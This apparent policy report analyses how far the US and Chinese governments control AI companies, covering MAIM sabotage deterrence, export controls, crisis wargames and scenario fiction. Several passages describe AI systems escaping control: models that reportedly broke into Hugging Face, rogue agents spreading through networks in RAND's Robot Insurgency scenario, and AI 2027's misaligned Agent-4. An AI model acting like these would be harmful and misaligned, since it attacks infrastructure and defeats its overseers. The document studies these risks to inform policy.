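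The Communist Party also has a presence inside companies. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate party organizations, and the 2017 intelligence law obliges organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. Founders know that officials can damage their businesses in other ways. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, the finance company founded by Jack Ma, two days before trading was due to begin. A company that remembers this may do what it thinks the party wants without receiving an order, which makes it hard to prove or rule out that the party instructed it.

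Officials have reportedly restricted travel as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States. The Information reported around the same time that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely. In 2026 China's economic planning agency blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents, even though its Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore.

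On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or API. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

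The American order of June treated foreigners' use of Fable 5 as an export. The Chinese draft restricts the transfer of the technology itself, but not foreigners' use of it. An American could keep asking a Chinese model questions, but a Chinese company might need a license to install the same model in a data center in Texas. The draft also would not restrict distillation of Chinese models through ordinary access.

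China has used such a list before. In August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing restricted exports of the kind of recommendation technology the app relies on. The restriction gave Beijing a say in the sale without requiring it to own ByteDance.

Beijing can use most of these powers faster than Washington can use its equivalents, and companies are less likely to defeat them in court. The powers work best on things that officials can see, such as a launch, a sale, a chip order or a trip abroad. Someone at DeepSeek could open accounts through a middleman, or start an unannounced training run, without doing any of these things. An American official may therefore be wrong to infer from Beijing's power over companies that it knew about a particular act.

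### Would Beijing seize a developer?

The Chinese government can take over an AI company. In February 2018 its insurance regulator took control of Anbang, a large private insurer, and ran it for two years while Anbang's chairman was prosecuted and imprisoned. A 2010 law on defense mobilization lets the state requisition civilian property. China's constitution promises compensation, but a founder could not expect a court to return the company within two months, the way the US Supreme Court returned seized steel mills to their owners in 1952.

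The stronger reason to doubt a seizure is that Beijing would gain little from it. It can already delay a product, keep researchers in the country and block a foreign buyer. It could also ask DeepSeek to help the army, which American officials say the company already does willingly.

A seizure would also harm China's AI industry. Researchers might try to leave, as they might after an American takeover. Founders of other companies would wonder whether they were next, and some would move abroad early, as Manus did. Zhipu and MiniMax have sold shares in Hong Kong, so a takeover would alarm investors whose money the industry needs.

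A seized company would probably lose foreign computing power too. Chinese developers have rented advanced American chips in overseas data centers, but since November 19 a US rule has required licenses for large amounts of such access. The US government would have even less reason to grant a license to a company the Chinese state had just taken over. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

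That potential loss may shrink over time. In April DeepSeek previewed a model adapted to Huawei's chips, and a developer that trained entirely on domestic hardware would have less to lose. Beijing's priorities might also change if a Chinese company came close to runaway AI self-improvement. It might then care less about investors than about deciding who could use the model, and it can learn little about work inside a company through its existing powers. It would probably start by sending officials into the company and restricting the staff, which would give it much of the practical control before any formal takeover.

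### Weights that no government can recall

Chinese developers often publish their model weights, which may be the most consequential decision a company can make without its government. Beijing could not withdraw Alibaba's Qwen models the way Washington withdrew Fable 5. Officials could stop Alibaba from publishing the next version and make Chinese websites remove the current one, but copies would remain on computers around the world. Other people have derived more than 113,000 models from Qwen, according to the Fudan analysis.

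Suppose that during a standoff a Chinese company published the weights of a model that could break into hospital networks. The Chinese government might regret this as much as the US government did, but neither could undo it, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could remove any safeguards with further training. Control is useful only before publication, so it matters who decides whether to publish.

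Until October the companies appear to have decided for themselves whether to release their model weights, mostly for commercial reasons. There is no public evidence that an official ordered a particular release. Free weights attract developers and help a less famous company compete with OpenAI. The government also had reasons to approve. In July the Ministry of Commerce cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

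DeepSeek previewed its V4 model on April 24, the day after the White House memo, and the Fudan analysis calls this "strategic timing". People had been expecting the model for some time, and DeepSeek could not have prepared it in a day, so at most it could have chosen the date of a launch that was already close. Even so, an American official could have taken the release for Beijing's answer to Kratsios.

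The draft export controls would give the government a larger part in deciding whether to publish a restricted model's weights, because publication would need a license. The ministry proposes a simpler procedure for open-source releases. Technology that companies have already published would be exempt, so a developer could be tempted to publish before the final list takes effect. The registration requirement would at least give officials notice.

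A license would also affect the state's responsibility. The company would still publish the weights, but a ministry would grant the license, and under Article 4 that would be an act of the state. If the model later helped someone attack American hospitals, Beijing could deny that it intended the harm but not that it approved the release. If the company had published without permission, Beijing could truthfully say that the company had violated Chinese law, and Washington would have to decide whether to believe that a Chinese company had defied the state.

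### Each side sees a plan

American officials tend to think the Chinese Communist Party is behind what Chinese companies do, and Chinese writers similarly think American companies and their government act together. The Fudan analysis describes "coordinated action across the U.S. government and industry". It lists the White House memo, the bills in Congress, the State Department's cable and an arrangement under which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared information about distillation.

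Those events did happen, and some of them were coordinated. But when Fudan published the analysis in May, the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, and three weeks later the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to the company's best models. According to Just Security, the companies limited even their information sharing because they feared breaking American competition law. A Chinese official who believed in a single American campaign would have badly misjudged Anthropic's relations with the government. Jervis's ninth hypothesis predicts this error, and American officials who treat six competing Chinese companies as one project may be making it too.

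It is more reasonable to suspect official approval of a prominent Chinese launch than of an American one. The Communist Party openly claims authority over private companies, and a Chinese developer cannot sue the defense ministry and win in the way Anthropic sued the Pentagon. But a government's power to stop a company is weak evidence that it ordered what the company did, particularly when the company had its own reasons to do it and tried to hide it.

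Both governments also make it easier to mistake a company's actions for the state's by speaking for their companies. Kratsios wrote that the campaigns exploited "American expertise and innovation", although the models belonged to private developers. Chinese officials present Moonshot's and DeepSeek's successes as national successes. Liu Wei, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that Washington was "forcibly linking corporate technological activities to the Chinese government". Liu has a point about the evidence, but Beijing makes the same link when it takes credit for what the companies achieve.

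Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Before publicly accusing the other government, officials could use the channel to ask whether it knew what a company had done. The answer would help only if that government knew what its companies were doing and the side asking believed the answer.

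American officials may soon have to explain a company's conduct. In their September advisory, the three agencies suggested that AI developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A company that followed this advice would not meet Article 8's test of instruction or control, because the agencies only recommended the practice. But if Moonshot found that a model had learned from altered answers, Chinese officials would have an American government document that recommended altering them.

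## Threatening to sabotage an AI project that belongs to a company

A government that cannot find out what a foreign AI company is doing, or does not believe what it is told, may threaten to sabotage the company's work. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on that threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect a state to disable a rival's AI project before it can give the rival lasting dominance. If the leading states all know this, none gains much by racing for a monopoly on superintelligence.

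The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to stop an AI project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack afterward as in nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

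### From spying to open war

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. The last column of the table applies it to a company's project.

| Step | What the rival state does | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Hacks the developer or recruits its staff to learn how far the project has got | Perhaps nobody |
| Covert sabotage | Tampers with training data or quietly spoils a training run | The company's engineers, who may suspect a bug |
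| Overt cyberattack | Disables a data center's cooling or power | The company and its customers |
| Physical strike | Bombs data centers | Everyone |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI | Everyone |

Each step is supposed to give the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if all other communication fails, an early attack can serve to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. With a private project, that warning may never reach the government. An engineer whose training run goes wrong will look for a bug, return to the last good copy of the model and perhaps tell nobody outside the company. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. A Chinese saboteur could escalate in the belief that the US government had ignored a warning it never received.

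For the threat to work, both sides must know that their projects are vulnerable and understand the escalation ladder. They should not harden data centers against attack, and they should build them in remote places, where a strike would kill few people. They also need enough transparency, and eventually inspections, to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

Companies control many of these conditions. They choose sites for cheap power and quick permits, and they protect their computers for business reasons. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that hardened its project and dismissed negotiation would give "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. But a company might harden its servers only to keep criminals from stealing its model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer light domestic regulation to nationalization, so their plan would leave these choices largely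 to companies.

### What the critics doubt

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which huge numbers of AI systems design the next generation without people. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A state can approach the line in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. MIRI, a research institute that favors halting advanced AI development, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a rival that waits for autonomous research has almost no time left to react. It would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers.

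Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give such research months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise, since the United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring retaliation, yet no rival has taken the grid down. That is a fair point about governments, which employ people to interpret each other's warnings, but a vague line would restrain competing companies less because each could reason that it was safe to go as far as its boldest competitor already had.

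A state also has to see what it is trying to deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some of which spread their work over several sites. Spies could mistake a large purchase of chips for a race to superintelligence when the buyer was only expanding its cloud service. They could also miss a better algorithm, which requires no new construction. DeepSeek's R1 model reportedly surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors.

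MIRI doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja think delay is still useful, because a developer that has to defend itself has fewer resources for research and diplomats gain time. But if sabotage stopped only the leading American company, the next one would take the lead, so Beijing would have to hit several at once. That would look much more like a war.

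Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Washington could deter sabotage by promising massive retaliation and making its projects harder to attack. They also list unclear attribution among MAIM's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone knows who did it. That is true, but if Washington doesn't know who attacked, it cannot learn from the attack where Beijing's limits are.

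Delaney later quantified the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimating a probability of about 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, 60% that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and 60% that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. These are one analyst's judgments, and Delaney acknowledges treating the United States as a single actor even though private companies make many of the key decisions.

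Formal models make the same simplification. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as the two main players. If they play only once, both choose sabotage, although both would grow richer by cooperating. The result might be different in a model where neither government could be sure what its own companies would do, because a government could choose to cooperate and still appear to have defected.

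### Whom the threat is meant to move

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which discourages an opponent from starting something, from compellence, which makes an opponent act. A rival that demands an end to training already under way is attempting compellence. The rival has to set a deadline and convince the other side that complying will end the danger, but neither helps if the threatened party cannot comply.

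A company's executives could halt a project fastest, and a foreign state might threaten them directly. Russia's warnings about satellites seem to have worked on Elon Musk. But a company that halts alone gives up its lead to its domestic competitors. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that halting is about as bad for a developer as being sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. A private company has an even stronger incentive to gamble that the threat is a bluff, because it keeps the profits if it is right, while the whole country shares the risk of war.

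The home government bears more of that risk and so has more reason to give way. To halt training, it must know which runs to stop, have legal power over them, and use that power on every developer before the deadline. The June 2026 order showed that Washington could take a product offline within a day, but it did not cover training. Beijing may not know what Chinese developers are running internally.

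A government may also choose not to use the power it has. MIRI suggests that officials could let private companies continue for fear that intervening would spoil their chance of winning. Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role once China attacks. That is likely, but deterrence will have failed by then.

A foreign threat could also help a president who already wanted a halt, by giving Congress a reason to pass the necessary law quickly. But stopping under threat looks weak. Delaney points out that the government could describe a slowdown as a response to its own safety worries. A company could make that explanation more believable by pausing training and giving its own safety reasons, as OpenAI did for two weeks. A president could accept a longer pause of that kind without appearing to obey Beijing.

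### A slope that neither side fully controls

Schelling also explained how a state can make a threat that it would be mad to carry out. It can hardly expect to be believed if it threatens to start a nuclear war deliberately, but it can take steps that might cause one by accident. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he called this a threat that leaves something to chance. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope where people may slip, rather than the sharp edge of a cliff. Two opponents who walk down it together share a growing risk, and the one who can tolerate less risk turns back.

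Private AI companies make a crisis harder for governments to control. Even if the American and Chinese presidents both wanted to stop escalating, a company could release a model that night, or an employee could leak an alarming test result. This risk makes a threat of sabotage easier to believe. China would only have to claim that another month of training could lead to something neither government wanted, not that it would calmly choose to bomb Texas.

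But pressure of this kind works only if the side that gives way can reduce the danger. If Washington decides to yield but the company continues training, the risk keeps growing and China has gained nothing by creating it.

A government can also benefit from having weak control over a company. Schelling observed that a negotiator may get a better deal by having no freedom to compromise, for instance because a legislature has forbidden it. A government could similarly say that it cannot control the company. Officials would express regret while the company kept training its models and the country kept its lead.

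Pakistan offered a similar excuse in 2004. The nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to passing on weapons technology and said he had acted without the government's permission. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The US government, which wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, publicly accepted the explanation. Khan had run a state laboratory, so foreign governments had more reason to doubt his story than if he had run a private company.

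A rival could announce in advance that it will hold a government responsible for everything its AI companies do. The government would then gain nothing by falsely claiming that a company had defied it, and would have a reason to bring its companies under control. But the rival could also end up punishing an honest government whose orders a chief executive really had defied, and in the worst case the two states could go to war over a decision the company made on its own.

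### An illustration: training continues after a promised halt

The following numbers are invented, as an illustration. A government promises that a developer will halt, but the rival's spies discover that it is still training. The rival had thought it equally likely that the promise was sincere or false. If it was false, training would continue with probability 0.95. If it was sincere but the government had only weak control over the company, training would continue with probability 0.4. The rival's belief that the promise was false should now be:

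(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.70

If everyone knows that the government controls its companies well, the 0.4 falls to 0.1 and the answer rises to about 0.90.

| | Weak control | Strong control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that training continues if the promise was sincere | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that training continues overall | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Belief in bad faith if training continues | about 70% | about 90% |
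| Belief in bad faith if training stops | about 8% | about 5% |

The better a government controls its companies, the less often they will defy it, but the more reason a rival has to suspect bad faith when training continues. Suppose the rival would attack if it were more than 80% sure of bad faith. If control were weak, it would never attack, so a lying government could let training continue and blame disobedient companies. If control were strong, it would attack whenever training continued, including the one time in ten that a sincere government had tried to stop the training and failed.

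A rival could also misjudge how much control the government has. If Beijing took the June order as proof that Washington can stop training as easily as it can withdraw a product, it would use 0.1 instead of the correct 0.4, and would be 90% sure of American bad faith when the evidence justified only 70%.

The government's next actions can change the rival's view of whether it is lying. Suppose a sincere government would publicly order the company to stop within a week with probability 0.8, and a lying one with probability 0.2. Under weak control, an order would lower the rival's belief in bad faith from 70% to about 37%, and a week without one would raise it to about 90%. A government that had lost control of a company would therefore do better to act visibly against it, even if it expected to lose in court, than to explain itself privately. The evidence would weaken if lying governments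 learned to stage such orders, so cutting off the data center's electricity would be more convincing than sending a letter.

### Whether an attack on a company is an attack on its state

Where a building stands matters more in law than who owns it. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state's territory, so a Chinese missile that hit an Amazon data center in Virginia would be an attack on the United States, whoever owned the building. For a ship, the flag matters more than the owner. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice wrote that an attack on the tanker *Texaco Caribbean* was not in itself an attack on the United States, because the ship, whoever owned it, did not fly the American flag. By similar reasoning, a missile that hit an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates would primarily be an attack on the Emirates.

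Cyberattacks are harder to classify. In 2014 North Korean hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures, a California studio with a Japanese parent company. President Obama called it cyber-vandalism rather than an act of war, and the United States responded with sanctions. Covert sabotage of a training run might get a similar response. But Wildeford and Delaney point to the US nuclear posture review of 2018, which allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The review included attacks on civilian infrastructure and made no exception for private property. The American response seems to depend on how much damage an attack does, and no rival can be certain how much would provoke military retaliation.

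Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the attacker would be defending itself, because a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. International law gives this argument little support. The UN Charter allows self-defense against an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Striking first may be legal when an attack is imminent, but preventive war usually is not. If a company was training the model on its own initiative, the attacker's case would be weaker still, because the company's conduct would not meet the legal tests for attributing it to the state. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. Frightened leaders might attack before then, but their victim would have a strong legal claim that they had struck first.

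The damage would also spread beyond the company. Anthropic uses Amazon's computers, so an attack on an Anthropic training run could disrupt hospitals, banks and government agencies that rent machines in the same building. Delaney also lists assassinating leading AI researchers among the actions China might take. The victims would be private employees, but no American president could treat their deaths as a matter for their employer alone.

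### Reassuring a frightened rival

The political scientist Karl Mueller considers how to prevent such attacks in a chapter of RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Mueller argues that stability depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what leaders believe it can do. A government can make an attack look unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to the rival, but private ownership of the AI project complicates all three.

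Protection costs money and slows research, and companies that see no need for it can resist. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which covert sabotage may conceal. Mueller even considers it possible that AI companies would attack their commercial rivals, which would give investigators more suspects.

Mueller advises Washington to reassure China by not exaggerating the military advantages of advanced AI. But the government's statements get much less attention than those of companies that attract investment by promising enormous change. On the day an American diplomat tells Beijing that nobody expects a decisive lead, a chief executive could be telling investors to expect one. Washington could also follow the MAIM proposal and leave the industry open to attack, so that China could always stop a dangerous project. Mueller doubts that this would be easy, because the industry has many duplicate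 facilities and belongs to several private companies.

Chinese leaders may not want to attack, because they could let American companies take the risks, then steal the results themselves and try to put them to better use. Mueller adds that they might doubt Washington's ability to control a powerful system built by an American company. That doubt could calm them, because an uncontrolled system is a poor weapon, or alarm them, because no promise from Washington would bind the company that had the system.

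Other proposals try to reduce the need for threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country that could lose a data center without losing its position would have less reason to panic or strike first. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which depends on each side's ability to stop the other. Companies would also have to pay for spare capacity they might never need, unless the government did.

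### A cartel of states and companies

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose including companies in the agreement itself. They think ordinary arms control will fail for AI because civilian and military systems look alike, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose commercial and military secrets. Under their proposal, the leading states and companies would form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members could add verifiable digital marks to military systems, run those systems on separate hardware and submit them to audits. Outsiders would have to accept the same standards to buy advanced military AI from members.

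Companies have joined restrictive arrangements before, and Vaynman and Volpe find three commercial reasons for it:

- **Higher prices.** Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells for more, and some large retailers will not buy any other kind.
- **Fear of exclusion.** American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in sales.
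- **Government help.** Diamond companies in the Kimberley Process, which tries to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds, benefit from customs checks that they could not carry out themselves.

The cartel would address a weakness of MAIM, which leaves governments to make promises about projects they do not run. A developer that signed the rules would have its own reason to comply, because it would lose military contracts if it broke them. Its government could also cite a specific broken commitment when it acted against the company, and the rival state could check whether the penalty followed.

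But the proposed rules would not cover a company that used AI to speed up its own research, which is the activity rivals fear most. This would be civilian work, so the company would not have to mark or separate anything. The cartel would need another rule on when members must stop training, and inspectors to enforce it, which would again risk exposing secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe also say that members would have little reason to cheat only if a secret advantage were small and short-lived, the first state to reach human-level AI did not gain the power to eliminate its adversaries, and the rules did not reveal damaging corporate information. Runaway self-improvement would violate at least the first two conditions. Governments would therefore have to set up the cartel while the leading companies were still close in capability, and a member that later pulled far ahead would have the strongest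 reason to leave.

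## What players did with AI companies in simulated crises

No government is known to have faced a company that says it has built human-level AI while a rival state is racing to do the same. Researchers have asked players to act out this and similar situations. These games show how people reason in a crisis, but they don't show what governments will do.

RAND runs a large series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, often means AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, although experts disagree about the definition. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on security, for two hours. An expert briefs them on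 a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they recommend a response. The crisis then changes, usually getting worse, and they advise the president again. No one plays the AI companies or foreign governments, which appear only in the briefings, so no player can refuse an order or misread a signal.

By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, according to Girven, who works on the series. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

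### A company asks Washington for help

The Two Moonshots scenario comes closest to the crisis that rival states fear. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of it. Players first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company had crossed a performance threshold that it said was AGI, and it wanted direct government support.

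Players had to judge whether the technical claims behind China's 12-month schedule and the American company's announcement were true. The company was asking for help, so it had a reason to overstate its result. Players also defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought the government had. Two people could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the president had to act that week.

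Players also wanted to know how valuable it was to be first. They debated exactly how the United States would be in danger if China crossed the threshold before an American company did. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether the leader would keep its advantage or soon lose it.

After debating what was holding AI companies back, players often recommended investing capital in AI and relaxing energy regulations. They also saw opportunities to give AI developers proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. These measures would all speed up the companies' work. Players stressed that the government and AI companies needed a framework for working together as the technology became more powerful. RAND's main findings do not include a demand to nationalize a company or order it to stop.

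The scenario probably encouraged that answer, because the company came to the government willing to cooperate. Players might have tried to compel the company if it had refused to share its model or had announced that it would publish the weights.

Classified data could also arrive too late to help. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, while the whole Chinese program was supposed to last 12. A company that already worked for the Pentagon could start much sooner, so the choice of company to support might depend on old contracts as much as on who had the best model.

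Players disagreed most about what the government should try to achieve. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The two groups also saw the company's request for public money differently, because the money could speed up the race or come with conditions that slowed it down.

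How seriously players considered options that could undermine crisis stability depended on what they thought a state would gain by reaching AGI first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. A company that exaggerated its achievement could therefore push officials toward riskier moves without intending to. Bypassing those procedures would also leave officials less time to discover the exaggeration.

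Before the second turn, the American side of the race was a private project. US government funding and classified data would also give Chinese officials good reason to treat it as a state program, even if the company still decided what to train.

### An attack that nobody can attribute

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Players do not know who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

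RAND ran this scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. The participant table published by Smith and colleagues totals 50 people, 17 of them current or former US officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run only one player in 12 had a government background. The results therefore reflect the thinking of policy analysts as much as that of officials.

In every run, players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that would call for a forceful response to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted China in a broad international coalition. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with Beijing to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time.

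Players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted a way to find out who had made or owned an AI agent, and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. A company might not know the answer in time. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, and the scenario's two turns were also a week apart. By then, officials who blamed China could already have begun to mobilize.

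Players also needed companies' help to stop the attack. In all four runs, they wanted to switch off machines that the attackers might have taken over, but recognized that the government could not do this without the firms that made, sold and operated the machines. Some of those firms might be abroad, because many of the robots might be imported. Players were unsure how to organize such a shutdown, and some suggested building physical switches into the machines. Commerce's task in June 2026 was easier because it needed only Anthropic's cooperation.

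Many players pointed out that most AI experts work for private companies. Some wanted the government to build its own team to analyse dangerous models quickly, while others preferred an arrangement for getting help from AI developers. In one run, players noted that a rogue agent would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications. An official might then be unable to trust even a phone call like the one Colin Kahl made to Elon Musk in 2022.

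At least some players in every run also wanted to keep developing AI during the emergency, because they expected to need it for cyberdefense. So American developers could be training new models while Washington asked Beijing to help contain an AI disaster, and Chinese officials might suspect that the United States was using the emergency to get ahead. Players in all four runs wanted to set up a back channel with Beijing beforehand, and Washington could use it to explain what the companies were doing.

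In another scenario, Viral Uplift, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether regulation should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and about how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. The capability they considered most important was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would not require any control over AI developers.

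### What executives could do without an order

RAND also has a Business and Civil Society scenario, in which players act as leaders from those two fields, according to the description reproduced in Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026). *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) contains more detailed advice for executives, based on five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research. Its recommendations are the researchers' own conclusions, so they are only indirect evidence of what executives would want in a crisis.

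These proposals start from the view that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. Frontier developers and cloud providers could keep separate staff for AI risks, give employees a formal way to escalate concerns, and write safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Smaller companies could make a named executive responsible, list where they use AI, and make sure a human can override it. Large customers, investors and insurers could favor developers with good safety practices.

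The Robot Insurgency players did not know which vulnerable machines were in use or how to switch them off selectively. A company with an up-to-date list of machines in use and working overrides could give officials that information. If employees had a formal way to raise concerns, they might also bring a dangerous test result to executives before someone leaked it to a newspaper.

The RAND players wanted the government to be able to get answers and shutdowns from companies at short notice, whereas Cibralic and colleagues mostly describe preparations that companies could choose to make under existing law. An insurer can charge a reckless developer more at renewal, but that does little when a rival state wants a training run stopped within days.

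### When players run the companies

In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game developed by researchers in Britain and the United States, separate players act as the AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most took place before systems like ChatGPT had become part of ordinary politics, so they are now a historical record of how people imagined an AI race.

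Four teams usually play the United States, China and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator works out the results of all the moves together. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team builds it, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

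The companies generally raced each other. They emphasized safety to governments but often neglected it in their own research, or tried to get governments to pay for it. They also lobbied the other country's government directly. In one example, Microsoft signed a treaty that forbade it to advance AI capabilities until the safety research was complete, then continued in secret. A government that had relied on that treaty to reassure China would have unknowingly given a false assurance.

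Teams usually split into national blocs. The players running China often sat at the same table as those running Tencent or Baidu and planned moves with them, although the rules made them separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. American companies also tended to side with the US government.

The behavior of the Chinese bloc is weak evidence about China, because none of the 43 games took place there, while 21 took place in Britain and seven in the United States. The games show that mostly Western groups, when asked to play a Chinese company and its government, treated them as one actor, as Jervis's ninth hypothesis would predict.

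In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from completing transformative AI. Companies took part in these attacks as well as being targets. China and Tencent, for example, jointly launched a cyber operation against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Competition between American companies also gave China a reason to attack. China was more likely to use physical force when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety to beat each other.

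The games do not provide a reliable rate of state takeovers of AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the United States and China raced each other directly in "a large minority of games", and that this often required nationalization. But their definition of nationalization includes public-private partnerships, in which a company may stay in private hands. They found full nationalization easier in China and partnerships easier in the United States. Facilitators also used different methods to decide whether an attempted nationalization succeeded.

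In most games, states competed through AI companies by funding, buying from or partnering with them. This resembles soft nationalization and developed without any team having to seize a company. Companies usually cooperated on safety only after a government stepped in, and even then they often deceived each other.

Players representing American companies and officials also often clashed over autonomous weapons, but they reached agreements on policy or resources. The Pentagon and Anthropic did not reach an agreement in 2026. Two or three people playing a government can settle such a dispute at one table, whereas the real government was punishing Anthropic while negotiating with it.

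Some of these results follow from the game's design. Unless governments act early, the rules let companies race ahead and create problems that states then have to solve, so it is unsurprising that policy was usually slow and reactive. The review relies on the recollections of three facilitators, who had also helped design the game, and on written reports covering 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included people who worked on AI or were training to do so, which made the moves better informed but also meant that many players had thought about an AI race before playing.

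### A story with one leading company, and one with three

Written scenarios can follow a single company's decision for months. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is well ahead of its competitors. Its researchers find evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. A committee of company leaders and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power.

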